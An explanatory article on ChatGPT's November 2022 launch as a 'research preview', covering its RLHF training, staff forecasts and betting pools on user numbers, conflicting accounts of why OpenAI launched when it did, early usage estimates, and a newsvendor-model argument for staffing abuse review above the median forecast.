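# ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview": what OpenAI expected at launch and how it prepared

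## What did OpenAI release on 30 November 2022, and what did it call it?

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, publicly released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed messages in conversation. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use it for free, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It later set up a capped-profit company under the non-profit because it could not otherwise raise enough money for its research, the journalist Karen Hao told Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*.

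OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a few posts on Twitter by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the blog post, OpenAI (2022) called the release a "research preview". It was free and unfinished, and the company hoped to learn from people's reactions to it. A million people signed up within five days, far more than most of the staff had guessed. The staff had prepared for a modest release, and it was modest technically, since it put a chat window on a kind of model that OpenAI already sold.

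### An existing model with a new interface

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. One that predicts well enough can write essays, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI released a model called GPT-3 in 2020 and followed it with an improved family, GPT-3.5. It made ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022.

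OpenAI sold access to these models through its API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. An OpenAI engineering lead told The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* that developers and companies use the API to build AI into their own products. Programmers could therefore work with GPT-3.5 models months before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI had not pitched those earlier versions to the general public.

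In its launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT, a model it had trained to follow an instruction and reply in detail. Models that only predict text may continue an instruction in the same vein instead of carrying it out, and OpenAI developed InstructGPT to fix this. It published the research on 27 January 2022, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*.

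OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that human raters prefer. This training had three steps for ChatGPT.

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had recast as dialogues, and trained the model to imitate the result.
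2. The company took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked out one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. From the rankings it built a reward model, a second program that scores an answer by how well a rater would probably like it.
3. It then adjusted the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, using an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, and went through the process several times.

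*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a news item from December 2022, said that ChatGPT was trained in the same manner as InstructGPT, "but on conversations". OpenAI illustrated the benefit by comparing the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was, as if the visit had happened. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

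Developers had known the GPT-3.5 family for months when ChatGPT came out, but OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model in that family, only two days earlier, on Monday 28 November. According to the data company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat (2022), the previous model had learned from human-written examples and from samples that scored well, while text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF proper.

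The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traced the chat window to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational form and began building a similar interface for GPT-3.5. They called it "Chat with GPT-3.5" until they shortened the name to ChatGPT, which product head Nick Turley remembers as a split-second decision.

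### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI first titled its announcement *ChatGPT: Optimizing Language Models for Dialogue*, which reads like the title of a technical paper. The company said it was releasing the chatbot "to get users' feedback and learn about [the model's] strengths and weaknesses". The next sentence was "During the research preview, usage of ChatGPT is free". The phrase "research preview" appears nowhere else in the post, and OpenAI did not define it. OpenAI set no end date or limit on the number of users, and it invited readers to try the chatbot immediately.

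The announcement was franker about faults than product announcements usually are. The first of the five limitations OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, because the reward model scores answers by what raters prefer, and raters can prefer a false answer. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Learning from human examples misleads the model, because the right answer depends on what the model knows, while the examples show what the human knew. A trainer who writes down a fact the model never learned is in effect teaching it to sound sure of things it does not know.

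OpenAI also warned that a small change in the wording of a question could turn "I don't know" into a correct answer. ChatGPT was wordy, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. It also guessed what ambiguous questions meant when it should have asked. Finally, ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior", and OpenAI expected the Moderation API, its automatic filter for unsafe text, to miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

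The post closed by describing ChatGPT as "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". Under this policy, OpenAI releases a system early, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next, stronger system. Lessons from two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex, had shaped ChatGPT's safety measures, and OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output. The company asked users to report bad answers through the interface and offered a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It said it particularly wanted reports of harm arising in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to provoke the model, and hoped to learn of problems it did not yet know about.

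On Twitter, Altman likewise called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release", in a thread that the developer Simon Willison (2025) has partly reproduced. He also wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal". According to Semana's *ChatGPT cumple cuatro años* (2026), which printed the posts in Spanish, he predicted that people would soon have assistants that answered questions and gave advice, later something that did tasks for them, and eventually something that discovered new knowledge.

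OpenAI kept to its modest description after ChatGPT became popular. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's 1-year anniversary* (2023) quotes a post from about two weeks after the launch in which Altman warned that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. On 1 February 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), which announced a $20-a-month subscription, repeated that the company had launched ChatGPT "as a research preview" to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Four years after the launch, Altman called it a "bumbling preview", as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported.

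### The phrase used inside the company

OpenAI's internal name for the release was "low-key research preview". Users could see the term "research preview", which meant that the product was unfinished and there to be learned from. "Low-key", which does not appear in the launch post, referred to how much publicity the company intended.

In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that the launch had happened. The passage, excerpted by Willison (2023), adds that the phrase "low-key research preview" became an instant meme and that employees had it made into laptop stickers. According to Hendrix, the story drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. In November 2025 the magazine reported that OpenAI had told staff not to frame the release as a product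 launch.

People at OpenAI have since used the phrase "low-key research preview" openly. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, used it in a November 2023 post on X, writing that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, the next, stronger model, as Business Insider reported. The Verge, after interviewing four staff members, described the phrase as a running joke.

These accounts all date from a year or more after the launch, when the phrase was funny because it had turned out so wrong, so there is some reason to be cautious about how widely people used it beforehand. The attitude behind it is better supported, since Altman used the words "early demo" and "research release" on the day of the launch.

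### Two weeks in November

OpenAI could have waited and built its chatbot on GPT-4, which was already in development and would have made it better. Published accounts of how the company came to launch on 30 November 2022 instead overlap a good deal but differ in places.

The Verge's account is the best sourced, because its witnesses are named. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, researchers who worked on ChatGPT, remembered a debate inside the team. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4, and others wanted more polish, having watched other companies' half-finished bots fail. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model that had generated false research. The team also debated whether to replace the general chatbot with a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping it broad. Fedus and Kim say he also cast the deciding vote on timing, with two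 weeks left in the month. He and Altman had pushed for an early release because they believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

Reuters gave a different account in June 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, in a story that Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. They said OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat-based assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, by their account, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff who had left in late 2020, was working on a chatbot, and Altman ordered a competing product as fast as possible. One of the four recalled the mood changing abruptly to "we got to ship this in two weeks". Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) gives much the same cause but describes the rumour as false.

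Anthropic did already have a chatbot. Reuters reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company chose not to release Claude because it feared starting an arms race. His account flatters his own company, but it fits the timing, since Claude did not reach the public until 14 March 2023. If OpenAI's leaders had heard that a rival chatbot existed, they had heard correctly, but nothing in the later record shows that its release was imminent.

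Forbes reported in February 2023, in a passage that Willison quoted in 2025, that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Forbes quoted Brockman as saying, "None of us were that enamored by it." Fedus and Kim also remembered an argument over narrower tools, though they did not describe the chatbot as shelved. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, published in the New York Times the same month, reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to Willison's summary.

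| Account | Who speaks | Who pressed for the launch | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, February 2023 | Brockman, named, on staff opinion of the chatbot | Altman and colleagues | Other tools had failed to catch on; AI was booming |
| The Verge, December 2024 | Fedus, Kim and Turley, named | Schulman, with Altman | Getting AI to people quickly |
| Reuters, June 2026 | Four unnamed people | Altman | Rumour of a rival chatbot |

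The timetable is the best-supported detail. Named and unnamed sources, speaking to different reporters, said the decision came in mid-November and preparation took about two weeks. The accounts differ only slightly on whether staff had to create a chatbot or just finish one. Kim told The Verge that they had built much of the system by then, and Reuters' sources said Schulman was already working on a chat interface.

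OpenAI's motive for the timing is harder to establish. People still working at OpenAI in 2024 had good reason to recall wanting to share the technology and to leave out the rival. Reuters was reporting on a feud, and readers cannot check its sources' loyalties. Hao's book is not fully independent of the 2023 Atlantic article, which she co-wrote. Schulman could settle some of this, but he had left for Anthropic by the time of The Verge's article and did not respond to Reuters. The most likely explanation, though this is an inference, is that the rumour prompted a decision on an existing disagreement. Schulman already favoured releasing early and had something nearly ready, and Altman now had a reason to hurry. Wanting to learn from users and wanting to be first would both have favoured the same date.

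In the rush to release, the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim said nobody had yet tested the system for security weaknesses, so the team spent much of the two weeks red-teaming it, which means trying to make it misbehave before the public can. Turley told The Verge that he would not have wanted to ship ChatGPT just before a holiday week if he had known it was going to be a big deal. He had planned to release it, go home, and come back afterwards to see what people wanted from an AI assistant.

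## How many users did OpenAI expect?

Turley and his colleagues expected a small audience, so he could plan to go home for the holidays. Staff who knew about the launch had been guessing how small the audience would be, partly for fun. Three published accounts give their guesses, which are all low but differ slightly.

The Atlantic published the first account in November 2023. In the passage that Willison excerpted, Hao and Warzel wrote that some employees had started a betting pool on how many people might use ChatGPT during its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Their source was one unnamed employee.

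In December 2024, The Verge described a Slack poll in which OpenAI employees guessed how many users ChatGPT would get. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested that it might reach a million, colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic. The Verge did not say what period the guesses covered or which of its interviewees remembered the poll.

Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* reports that staff guessed how many people would try the chatbot by the weekend, three or four days after its Wednesday launch. Their guesses ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands. The book also says that OpenAI provided enough server capacity for 100,000 users, a figure that does not appear in the two articles.

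Altman gave a looser estimate before any of these accounts appeared. In a January 2023 interview at an event held by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, an audience member asked Altman what reaction he had expected. According to the transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", or about a tenth of the hype and users.

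He did not say which number he was dividing by ten. The commonly cited figure, which Tech Monitor mentioned in its write-up of the interview, was a million users in the first few days. A tenth of that is 100,000, the same as the highest bet and the server capacity. By the time he spoke, though, ChatGPT had been running for weeks and probably had well over ten million users, and a tenth of that would be far more than most of his staff had guessed. The 100,000 reading fits the other evidence better, but people often say "an order of magnitude" when they mean "a lot", so his remark is weak support for any particular number.

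| Account | Who remembered it | Period | Usual guesses | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman at StrictlyVC, January 2023 | Altman | Not given | About a tenth of the real number | Not given |
| The Atlantic, November 2023, excerpted by Willison | One unnamed employee | First week | Not given | 100,000 |
| The Verge, December 2024 | Not given | Not given | 10,000 to 50,000 | A million, which colleagues dismissed |
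| Hao's *Empire of AI*, 2025 | Not given | By the weekend | A few thousand to tens of thousands | Tens of thousands |

If somebody entered a million in the betting pool, the highest guess cannot have been 100,000. Staff may have guessed twice, once with bets and once on Slack, or the million may have been a comment that nobody counted as an entry. The 100,000 figure is also uncertain, because The Atlantic gives it as the highest bet and Hao's book gives it as the server capacity. Both could be true, or one of Hao's sources may have confused the two. The Verge's article is inconsistent about the million. It first describes it as a remark that colleagues dismissed, and later as OpenAI's "most ambitious 1-million-user target", though nothing else in the article suggests that anybody set a target.

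These three accounts come from only two separate sources, Hao's reporting and The Verge's, because the Atlantic article drew on the research for Hao's book, as Willison (2023) noted in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*. Both sources agree that the usual guess was in the tens of thousands or lower, so that much is reliable. It is also fairly safe to say that staff saw 100,000 as high. Only The Verge reports the suggestion of a million users, which matters less because nobody in that account took it seriously.

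These guesses may not have been OpenAI's forecast. Employees who had not heard about the launch took no part, and none of the accounts describes a forecast that managers drew up or approved. The company seems to have acted only on the server capacity figure. At 100,000, it was two to ten times the usual guesses in the Slack poll, which left some room for error, but OpenAI did nothing to keep sign-ups within that capacity. In *Inside ChatGPT*, the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, who interviewed Turley in August 2025, listed the lack of a waitlist among the launch's accidental decisions.

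### The people who hoped for more

Some of the team were more hopeful. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an MIT Technology Review article, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT, three months after the launch. Fedus said he knew the odds were against them because so many people had tried to build a general-purpose chatbot before, but that a private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy this one. Schulman said he had expected ChatGPT "to gain a following", but not to become popular with the mainstream.

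Neither man gave a number, and "a following" could mean 50,000 people as easily as 500,000. Both were talking about whether users would like the chatbot, not how many would come, which was the subject of the bets. Someone who expected a small, enthusiastic audience could have bet on 20,000. Their colleagues were less optimistic. Kim told The Verge that the team thought the public would respond with either total indifference or active contempt. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, was asked on the company's podcast whether he had expected the success and answered, "no honestly".

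Altman's memory of his own view became more favourable over time. At the StrictlyVC event he called himself "miscalibrated". The underlying model had been in the API for about ten months, so he had not foreseen how much ChatGPT would surprise people. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he said that many people at OpenAI had expected a flop and that he had thought it would do well, though nobody expected it to do as well as it did. Both statements can be true, because 100,000 users would have been a good result for a demo. Still, he made the second one when ChatGPT was already a huge success, and it makes his judgment look better than that of most of his colleagues.

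### A demo that was supposed to end

The staff also expected the audience to be temporary. Turley has described the plan at least three times, and his account has become more definite each time.

In December 2024, Nick Turley told The Verge about coming back after the holiday but did not mention closing ChatGPT. In August 2025, he said on Lenny's Podcast that OpenAI had meant to "get the data and then wind it down". In March 2026, speaking as OpenAI's head of product on the investors' podcast BG2, he also gave a timeframe. He said ChatGPT had been free because it was a demo that they were going to wind down after a month.

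The story deserves some suspicion because it gained so much detail in fifteen months. The 2026 version also makes the best anecdote, since ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by then. But there are reasons to believe its substance. In March 2023, before ChatGPT had such a legend around it, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team had originally intended it as a research preview. Altman told Stratechery that at launch the company still thought it would release GPT-4 in January. If so, a chatbot running on the older model would have needed to last only a month or two, although he did not say that anybody planned to switch it off. Offering ChatGPT for free also fits this account, since giving away a service that costs money to run is much easier to justify if it will soon end.

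OpenAI did not tell the public any of this, so people who signed up in December could not have known that it might close the service in January. The evidence for the month-long plan is therefore Turley's memory.

Staff kept expecting interest to fade even as it grew. On OpenAI's podcast in July 2025, Turley said that on the first day he thought the dashboard that counted users was broken (OpenAI, 2025). On the second, he attributed the traffic to Japanese Reddit users and wondered whether it was a local craze. By the third, he accepted that ChatGPT had gone viral but was sure that it would "die off". On the fourth, he decided that it was going to change the world.

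Accounts differ on when OpenAI recognised ChatGPT's success. Fedus told The Verge that the team realised the day after the launch that this was big. Altman told Stratechery that traffic broke the servers every day and dropped every night, when everyone said it was over, but the next day's peak was always higher. By the fifth day he recognised the pattern from his time running Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, where he had watched Reddit, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe grow in the same way. He said he then called the company together and told everyone that things were about to get very crazy.

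Another memory of Altman seems at odds with that. Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast and was at the company in 2022, recalled the Christmas party, when ChatGPT had been out for several weeks. He said Altman told them that it had been exciting to watch but that, "the internet being the internet", it was going to die down. Mayne thought everybody had felt the same, and his guests, Turley and Chen, did not correct him.

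Both stories could be true if Altman prepared for growth while warning a tired staff not to count on it. If only one is, Mayne's account of the party is the safer choice. He was speaking on OpenAI's own programme and had no obvious reason to invent a wrong prediction for its chief executive, whereas in Altman's version, Altman foresaw what nobody else did.

Nearly everyone who described the low forecasts did so after ChatGPT had succeeded, and none of the accounts reproduces the Slack poll or the list of bets. OpenAI's staff had reasons to remember their guesses as lower than they were, because a surprise hit makes a better story than a planned one and a low forecast is a convenient excuse for anything that went wrong afterwards. But Hao's reporting, which is critical of the company, and The Verge's interviewees, who were mostly friendly to it, describe guesses in the same range. The company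 also acted as if it believed the low forecasts. It released ChatGPT just before the holidays, free and without a waitlist, and announced it with a blog post and a few tweets. These facts do not depend on anyone's memory, and they make it unlikely that staff privately expected a million users and later forgot.

### A million in five days

OpenAI's leaders announced the figure of one million users. The Atlantic credits it to a tweet by Brockman, the company's president, while *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) credits it to Altman. Outsiders have had to take OpenAI's count on trust.

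The figure of one million counted people who had created an account. Reason (2023) wrote that a million people "had signed up", while Bove (2023), in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks*, used the looser word "users". The figure therefore included people who tried ChatGPT once and never came back. That suits the comparison well enough, because the betting pool was about how many people would use the tool in its first week, including those who used it only once.

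Set against a million, the guesses were wrong by these amounts:

- The highest bet, 100,000, was too low by a factor of 10. Altman's "one order of magnitude" comes to the same thing if he was thinking of the million.
- The usual Slack guesses, 10,000 to 50,000, were too low by a factor of 20 to 100.
- A guess of a few thousand, the bottom of Hao's range, was too low by a factor of several hundred.

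The Atlantic's bets covered seven days, but ChatGPT reached a million sign-ups after five, so by the end of the week the bets were further off than the million suggests. Hao's guesses ran only to the weekend, before OpenAI announced the million, so they were off by somewhat less. At an even pace of 200,000 sign-ups a day, ChatGPT would have passed the highest bet in half a day. Sign-ups probably started more slowly than that, although The Stack's *Could OpenAI's new ChatGPT displace Google?* reported that the service crashed promptly after launch.

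Reason noted that Instagram took two and a half months to reach a million users and Facebook took ten months. On that evidence, "wildly optimistic" was a fair reply to a colleague who predicted a million users in ChatGPT's first week.

OpenAI's server capacity is harder to compare with demand because Hao's figure of 100,000 users could mean people using ChatGPT at the same time or people spread over several days. A million accounts is also ten times that figure, but servers only have to handle the people using them at one time. If the 100,000 were simultaneous users, the servers might have comfortably handled a million sign-ups on a quiet day.

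### Thirty million or a hundred million?

Two very different counts of ChatGPT's users were in circulation two months after launch, one of which was more than 30 million. The New York Times reported that figure in February 2023, along with about five million visits a day, citing "two people with knowledge of the figures", as quoted by Willison. The Verge also gave more than 30 million, but it probably took the number from the Times, whose reporting it cites elsewhere in the same article.

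The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, with an average of 13 million different visitors a day, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS considered it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* also gives the bank's figure for the first month, 57 million.

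Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* explains that UBS worked partly from data supplied by Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. UBS did not have OpenAI's records. Willison says Similarweb bases its estimates on information that some browser extensions collect. A news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society also pointed out that the 100 million figure came from website visits, not from OpenAI.

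Website visitors are easier to count than users, but counting them overstates the number of users. The count includes people who found ChatGPT full and left, even if they never made an account. It may also count someone twice if they visited on a phone in the morning and a laptop in the afternoon. Reporters then confused visitors with users. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, cited 123 million from the same UBS note, calling them "unique visitors" under the headline and "active users" in the first sentence.

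The different definitions may not explain the whole gap. A service's monthly users are a subset of everyone who has ever signed up, so if both counts were accurate and measured the same thing, there could not be 100 million monthly users and only 30 million sign-ups. The daily figures also conflict. Every visitor makes at least one visit, yet UBS's figure was 13 million visitors a day and the Times's was five million visits. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* gives Similarweb's total for OpenAI's site in January, which works out to about 21.5 million visits a day, more than four times the Times's figure.

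The rest of OpenAI's website, which also carried its research papers and developer tools, probably explains little of the gap between the two counts. The whole site had only 18 million visits in November, when ChatGPT was open for a single day, which is less than 3 per cent of January's total. Either Similarweb counted many people who never started a conversation, or its estimate was too high. The Times's sources may also have been using an older or narrower count than readers assumed.

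Willison thought the Times's number was much more reliable. He was probably right, because its sources apparently knew OpenAI's own figures, but the sources were anonymous and the quoted sentence does not define "user". Thirty million is best read as a cautious figure for people who had tried ChatGPT by the end of January, and 100 million as a rough estimate of how many people visited the site that month.

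The bets covered only the first few days, so they cannot fairly be compared with the later figures of 30 million and 100 million users, which are 300 and 1,000 times the highest bet. None of the accounts includes a staff guess for January. The closest is Turley's plan to close the demo around New Year, which would have left it with no users in January.

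## Could OpenAI have foreseen the demand?

OpenAI could reasonably have forecast a few hundred thousand users, but not the million it got in five days. The staff had sensible reasons for guessing low, but most of them concerned the model's quality, which turned out to be a poor guide to how many people would want to try it. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, was better evidence of demand, since a million people had queued to use it a few months earlier.

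### Why a small audience seemed likely

Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from earlier models on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. It was easier to use, but benchmarks do not measure that. OpenAI's podcast included a similar recollection that the test scores made ChatGPT look like a model that had been out for months, with a new interface.

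The staff also had a better model to compare ChatGPT with. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. He said that whenever a new model arrives, people at the company see nothing but flaws in the old one. He called his failure to see that people would love GPT-3.5 "my prediction error". He was waiting for GPT-4, and thought of ChatGPT as a chance to test the company's servers and software before the stronger model came out in March 2023. Schulman told Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley, that nobody at OpenAI was that excited about ChatGPT when a much smarter model already existed. So at least some of OpenAI's leaders did foresee great demand, but they expected it to come with the next model.

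For months, no developer had built a successful chatbot on OpenAI's API, which also suggested that demand was limited. If the public had wanted one, some developer should have built it and made a lot of money. Altman told the StrictlyVC audience that OpenAI had kept trying to get people to build one, but they never quite had.

The lack of a popular general-purpose chatbot built on OpenAI's API was weak evidence about demand, because OpenAI had restricted such products. An answer on its developer forum, under the heading *Is it allowed if I use the API*, ruled out open-ended conversational AI because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or rely on it for medical or legal advice. Another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, explained that the rules limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose". When OpenAI dropped the API's waitlist in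 November 2021, it still prohibited some kinds of content and promised to widen the permitted uses as its safeguards improved. It is not clear how strictly the company was still enforcing the chatbot rules in 2022, but a developer who had read them would have had good reason not to spend money on a general-purpose chatbot.

Developer Jason Rohrer had built a chatbot called Samantha on OpenAI's technology. It drew little attention until the San Francisco Chronicle wrote about a man who had adapted it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to Futurism, interest then surged and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, but the company instead raised concerns about racist and sexual chatbots. Rohrer refused its terms, which included an automated monitoring tool, and OpenAI moved to cut him off. In September 2021 he posted that he had received Samantha's "death sentence" by email. This small episode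 showed that one newspaper story could make demand for an obscure chatbot of this kind exceed its capacity.

Two other disappointments came in 2022. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, and generated "virtually no buzz", The Verge reported. Then Meta withdrew Galactica, about a week before ChatGPT's launch according to a post by Fedus quoted in Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*. Neither was much evidence of how many people would use ChatGPT. People at the conference watched the Build chatbot but could not try it on their own work. Galactica's failure was a good reason to fear that people would treat ChatGPT with contempt, but not that few would try it.

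### Fifty friends, or two hundred paid testers

Before the launch, OpenAI shared a prototype of ChatGPT with about 50 friends and family members, and their reaction was lukewarm. Turley emailed each of them every day to ask how it was going. Fedus told The Verge that he could not recall exact figures but thought about 10 per cent of the group used it daily.

That is about five people. Even if the 50 had been a random sample of the public, five daily users would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. In fact, they knew the people who had built the chatbot, which may have made them more patient with it than strangers or led them to try it out of politeness.

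Other staff remember different numbers. Schulman told Manke that there were "maybe 30 or 40" friends and family, who liked ChatGPT but did not rave about it. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use it. The first two figures could easily describe the same group. Brockman's 200 may have been a separate group of hired testers or the total, or he may have misremembered after nearly four years. If they were hired, their lack of enthusiasm means less, since people paid to test software seldom keep using it for fun.

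Brockman told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that testers had not taken to the chatbot as OpenAI hoped because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI went back to the general chatbot only after its specialised tools had failed too, "almost as a Hail Mary". A small private test is bound to have this problem, because each tester has to think of things to type on their own. After the launch, people could copy one another's ideas from social media, which Schulman later listed among the reasons for ChatGPT's success.

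Some testers had no such trouble. Kim told The Verge about two friends, both company founders, who kept ChatGPT open from the start of the working day and talked to it for 12 to 16 hours. The team later took this kind of use as a sign that their product had staying power. Users of the narrower prototypes also evidently wanted something more general. Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of Turley's interview, says that a volunteer team spent a couple of months building tools for meetings and coding, and that each time users tried to make the tool do everything else the model could do.

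These signs are easier to read now than they were in November 2022. Two obsessive users out of 50 is fairly common in software, and most products with that many never reach a million people. The beta could measure how much people liked ChatGPT once they had it, but not how many would hear about it, because all the testers had been invited.

The last internal test was even less encouraging. On the night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, put ten difficult questions to the model. A guest on OpenAI's podcast recalled that Sutskever found "maybe only" five of the answers acceptable, and that staff were still deciding that night whether to launch. The story is second-hand and, according to the guest, famous inside the company, so it may have become neater with retelling. A score of five out of ten on hard questions mattered much less for a free tool that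 could also write a limerick or fix a spreadsheet than it would have for a reference book. The guest took the story as a lesson in how quickly the people who build a model stop noticing what is impressive about it.

### What DALL·E 2 had already shown

Only months before, OpenAI had launched DALL·E 2, a popular tool that makes images from written descriptions. The company let people in gradually. The steps below come from OpenAI's timeline and the posts it published at the time.

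| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and trusted users |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people from the waitlist each week |
| July | Beta: invitations to 1 million people from the waitlist over several weeks |
| September | Anyone, with no waitlist; more than 1.5 million active users |

The figure of a million comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), dated 20 July, in which the company said it would invite a million people "from our waitlist over the coming weeks". It did not give the waitlist's full length, so the list must have had at least a million people. By late September, DALL·E had more than 1.5 million active users making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

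So when a colleague suggested that ChatGPT might reach a million users, OpenAI had already seen that number with DALL·E 2. Whether the suggestion was "wildly optimistic" depends on the period. DALL·E 2 took roughly 15 weeks to collect its million names, or about 67,000 a week at an even pace. At that rate, ChatGPT would have had 67,000 users after a week, a little above most of the Slack guesses and below the 100,000 that OpenAI's servers could take. It would have had nearly 300,000 by the end of a month-long demo and a million by the middle of March. On this precedent, the plan was about right for a week but far too small for a month.

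OpenAI had reason to expect more demand for ChatGPT than for DALL·E 2. DALL·E 2 users received 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, then had to pay, while ChatGPT was free without a credit limit. DALL·E 2 also had a waitlist, and some people won't join one even for a product they would try if it were available immediately. According to Turley's interview summary, the decision to let everybody into ChatGPT at once was unprecedented for OpenAI, so staff could not have learned from an earlier launch how it would affect demand.

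There were also reasons to expect lower demand. Striking pictures are easier to share than paragraphs of text, and OpenAI's previous text product had grown slowly. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) quotes a June 2022 post in which Altman said that GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups. In November 2022, a forecaster could therefore have chosen a precedent that took two years to reach a million or one that took less than four months. ChatGPT used GPT-3's technology but was offered to the public like the faster-growing product, and staff seem to have thought mainly about the technology.

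### Why the best guess was the wrong number to plan with

Suppose the staff had weighed all this and still settled on 30,000 users as their middle guess. Even if that was an excellent forecast, it could have been a bad basis for deciding how many people should watch for abuse, because the true number was as likely to be above it as below.

Much of that work grows with use, and DALL·E 2 gives an idea of how fast. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May 2022, and that reviewers or software had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of those downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts. Even if people had shared every image, there would have been at most 1,500 flags in about six weeks, or some 35 a day. At the same rate, September's 2 million images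 a day could have produced up to 1,000 flags a day. OpenAI had months to prepare for that increase because it chose when to let people in.

A review team sized for the median forecast of demand will be too small half the time. If the forecast is too high, a few reviewers have little to do for a month. Underestimating demand is worse because reports of self-harm or fraud pile up unread, and the shortfall can be enormous, since an audience can't fall below zero but can be 30 times larger than expected. It therefore makes sense to staff for more than the median forecast.

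Operations research, the mathematics of planning under constraints, has a standard rule for this called the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller must decide in the morning how many copies to buy, before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of being one copy short and Co the cost of having one copy too many. An extra copy is worth buying as long as the chance that somebody will want it, multiplied by Cu, is greater than the chance that nobody will, multiplied by Co. The seller should stop where the two are equal, which gives the best quantity Q:

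P(demand ≤ Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If buying too much and buying too little cost the same, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the seller should buy enough to cover demand on half of days. If buying too little costs nine times as much, the right-hand side is 0.9 and the seller should buy enough to cover demand on nine days out of ten.

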